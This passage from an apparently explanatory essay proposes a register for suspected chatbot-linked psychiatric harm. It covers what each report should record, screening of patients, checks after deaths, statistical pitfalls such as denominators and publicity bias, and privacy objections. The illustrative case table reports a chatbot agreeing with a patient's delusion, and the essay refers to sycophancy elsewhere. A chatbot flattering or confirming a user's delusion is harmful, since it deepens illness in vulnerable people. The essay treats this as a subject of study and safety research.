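Ms. A's case would probably be rated AA. The bromide poisoning case would be AC, because doctors measured the bromide but never saw what ChatGPT wrote to the man. The case of the man who had taken several drugs would be AB, because his doctors had only part of his correspondence. Most of the Human Line reports would be CC. A researcher studying what chatbots write could use only the cases rated A or B for chatbot use, without discarding the others.

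None of these letters indicates cause, so an AA case could be a coincidence. Reviewers would judge cause afterwards, perhaps using categories from drug safety such as "possible" and "probable".

### What each report should contain

A busy doctor will not fill in a ten-page form, so the required record has to be short. Ruth's (invented) might look like this.

| Item | Ruth's entry | Why it matters |
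|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and model version | Name of the app; version confirmed by the company | Versions differ greatly in how they answer delusions |
| Dates | Nightly use from April; belief in a code from June; hospital in July | Shows which came first |
| Amount of use | About four hours a night by May | Allows a comparison of heavy and light users |
| Memory setting | On | Earlier conversations could shape later replies |
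| Earlier illness | None known | Helps separate a new illness from a relapse |
| Other possible causes | Father's death in March; four hours' sleep; no drugs | Needed to judge confounding |
| Relevant exchanges | Ruth asked whether the digits were a warning; the chatbot agreed | Shows who introduced the idea |
| Course after stopping | Improved over three weeks, while taking an antipsychotic | Records dechallenge and what else changed |
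| Chat log | Copied in July; Ruth agreed to its use in September | Preserves the evidence |
| Source of the suspicion | Her sister saw the messages before reading about other cases | Helps detect the effect of publicity |

Patients often can't say which model version they used, because it can change automatically, as it did for Ms. A. The company should therefore confirm which version produced each reply and whether the user had edited any of them, which was disputed in the Setzer case.

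### Asking every patient, and checking after a death

Hudon and Stip suggest that clinicians ask about AI use at first appointments and follow-ups, much as they ask about sleep and drugs. A nurse could ask which chatbots the patient uses, for how long and at what time of night. The nurse could also ask whether a chatbot has told the patient anything that people close to them dispute, or has changed their mind about treatment.

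Clinicians need to ask every patient about chatbot use, not only those whose delusions mention AI. Otherwise, chatbot users will look far more ill in the records than they are, and researchers will lack the cases of harmless use they need for comparison.

Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to send in brief reports of suspected cases, and patients who consent to donate their chat logs. Ideally, researchers would link these records to later admissions, detentions under mental health law, changes in medication and self-harm. They could then see whether a patient like the Danish student fell ill again, which a single report cannot show.

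After a death, the investigator could check for chatbot accounts along with letters and text messages. The record should distinguish "checked and found nothing" from "did not check". Suppose investigators check chatbot accounts in 200 of 1,000 suicides and find relevant conversations in 10. That is 1% of all the suicides and 5% of those checked, but neither figure is right for all 1,000. The 1% treats every unchecked case as having no relevant conversations, and the 5% is probably too high because investigators probably looked where they already had a suspicion. Checking a random sample would fix this with much less work than checking every death. Oregon's fact sheet for medical examiners shows that officials can change what examiners look for once they have a reason.

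### Denominators and independent reviewers

Companies would have to supply the number of users and their hours of use, by model version, month and age group. Either figure alone can mislead. If a register receives 60 reports about one chatbot and 30 about another in the same month, the first could have more reports per user but fewer per hour of use, because its users spend longer on it.

| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
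|---|---|---|
| Reports | 60 | 30 |
| Users | 20 million | 5 million |
| Average use that month | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| Reports per million users | 3 | 6 |
| Reports per million hours | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The register should publish reports both per user and per hour of use, because the two rates can rank chatbots differently. Suppose chatbot Y has twice as many reports per user as chatbot X but half as many per hour. If Y's design keeps people chatting longer, the extra hours should not make it look safer, and the rate per user is the better guide. The rate per hour may be fairer if Y attracts people who need a chatbot all day for work.

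The panel that judges the reports should not include anyone who works for the company or for anyone suing it. It might include psychiatrists, an epidemiologist and someone who knows how companies train and update these models. At least two members would grade each case without seeing each other's grades, and the panel would publish how often they agreed. The company could correct facts, such as the model version, but would have no vote.

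When the panel receives several similar cases, it would decide whether they are a signal, a pattern that justifies investigation but does not prove cause. It could then ask the company to search its stored conversations, or commission a matched comparison of logs, as described earlier. Morrin and colleagues add that people on the register could volunteer for supervised, low-risk experiments that compare, for example, different levels of chatbot sycophancy.

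### Finding a pattern when nobody knows the number of users

If companies refuse to supply denominators, researchers can still use a method from drug safety called disproportionality analysis. It checks whether one kind of harm accounts for an unusually large share of the reports about one product. Suppose a register holds these 800 reports:

| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other problems |
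|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 40 | 160 |
| All other chatbots | 30 | 570 |

Delusions make up 20% of the reports about X and 5% of those about the others. The reporting odds ratio compares the two:

reporting odds ratio = (40 / 160) / (30 / 570) = 4.75

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.9 to 7.9, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But the table contains only reports, and nobody knows how many people used each chatbot or how many fell ill without reporting it, so the ratio does not mean that X's users are 4.75 times as likely to develop delusions.

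The ratio also depends on the number of "other problems" reported. If half of those reported for X were complaints about billing, and the register stopped accepting them, the 160 would fall to 80 and the ratio would double to 9.5, with no new reports of delusions. The method can also miss a real danger, because a chatbot that caused more of every kind of harm would have more reports in both columns, and its ratio might look ordinary.

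#### How a news story could produce the same ratio

Now suppose X carries no special risk. Before any publicity, the register has eight reports of delusions for X, and the other three cells are unchanged. The ratio is (8 / 160) / (30 / 570) = 0.95, so X looks like its competitors.

A newspaper then runs a story about a man who became deluded while using X. Over the next month, 32 other users and relatives recognise something similar and report it. X now has 40 reports of delusions and 160 of other problems. The ratio is 4.75, as in the first table, even though neither the chatbot nor its users' risk of illness has changed.

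This is a realistic worry, as the surge in reports about the New Zealand antidepressant showed. The 32 people may well have had delusions while using X, as they reported, but users of the other chatbots had them too and didn't report them because they saw no story that prompted them to.

Publicity matters less if it affects every chatbot equally. If the newspaper had written about chatbots in general, and reports of delusions had risen fivefold for all of them, X would have 40 reports and the others 150. The ratio would still be 0.95.

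Researchers can partly check for the effect of publicity by recalculating the ratio using only reports that arrived before the story, or only those from hospitals that question every patient. They can also use the item on each form that records what made the reporter suspect the chatbot. If the ratio is about 4.75 in all of these checks, publicity becomes a much weaker explanation. Confounding could still explain the ratio, because X might attract more people who are already close to psychosis.

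### Objections to keeping such records

Privacy is probably the hardest problem, because the chat log is often both the best evidence and the most sensitive document a person has. Removing names may not hide who a user is. Hanson notes that a language model might identify somebody from distinctive details in the text, and that removing those details can destroy the meaning researchers need. Detecting a crisis also requires companies to infer things about users' mental health, which some state privacy laws restrict.

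Morrin and colleagues would keep names apart from transcripts, store both in secure research environments and limit who can see them. A central register could also hold only the short form for everyone and leave the log with the hospital until reviewers have a specific reason to read it. Ruth's log would still contain information about her sister, who never consented.

Consent is also difficult when the person is psychotic. A hospital could copy Ruth's log in July so that nothing is lost, ask her permission once she has recovered, and delete the copy if she refuses. Some people will refuse, and if they differ from those who agree, the sample will be biased. Researchers will have to accept that bias, since forcing people to hand over their conversations would be worse.

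#### Stigma and silence

A note of "AI psychosis" in Ruth's file could affect her for years and might lead the next doctor to blame the chatbot and overlook her bereavement. Hudon and Stip warn against treating ordinary attachment to technology as illness. Her doctor need only record the fact that she used a chatbot for about four hours a night.

A more serious objection is that people might stop asking for help. Some users tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and many say it helps them. A teenager who thinks the company will tell her parents may keep her suicidal thoughts to herself. Nobody knows how many users would do this, so a law requiring such warnings should include a way to find out.

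Adam's Law partly allows for this. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the law's text lets them connect the child directly to a crisis line instead if the threat is imminent. It also bars them from warning parents if doing so could put the child in serious danger.

A register of cases can rely on reports from doctors, patients or death investigators after something has gone wrong, without any company monitoring live users. People may still hide their chatbot use from a doctor they expect to disapprove, which is another reason to ask every patient in the same neutral way.

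#### Coincidences in the count

Any register that accepts suspected cases will include coincidences, where the chatbot didn't cause the harm. Hanson also warns that too many false reports could overwhelm the people who handle them. But doctors can't tell which cases are coincidences before reporting them, because that requires comparing many reports.

The greater danger is that people will misuse the totals. Suppose a register receives 50 reports of first psychotic episodes in a year among a million nightly users, when roughly 270 would be expected even if the chatbot had no effect. The register should publish both numbers together and explain that the lower number of reports does not show the chatbot is harmless. A newspaper or a lawyer may still quote only the 50, and a company may quote the 270 to defend its product.

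That risk justifies care in publishing the reports but is a weak reason not to collect them, because people already count cases from headlines, support groups and lawsuits, where a coincidence is much harder to spot.
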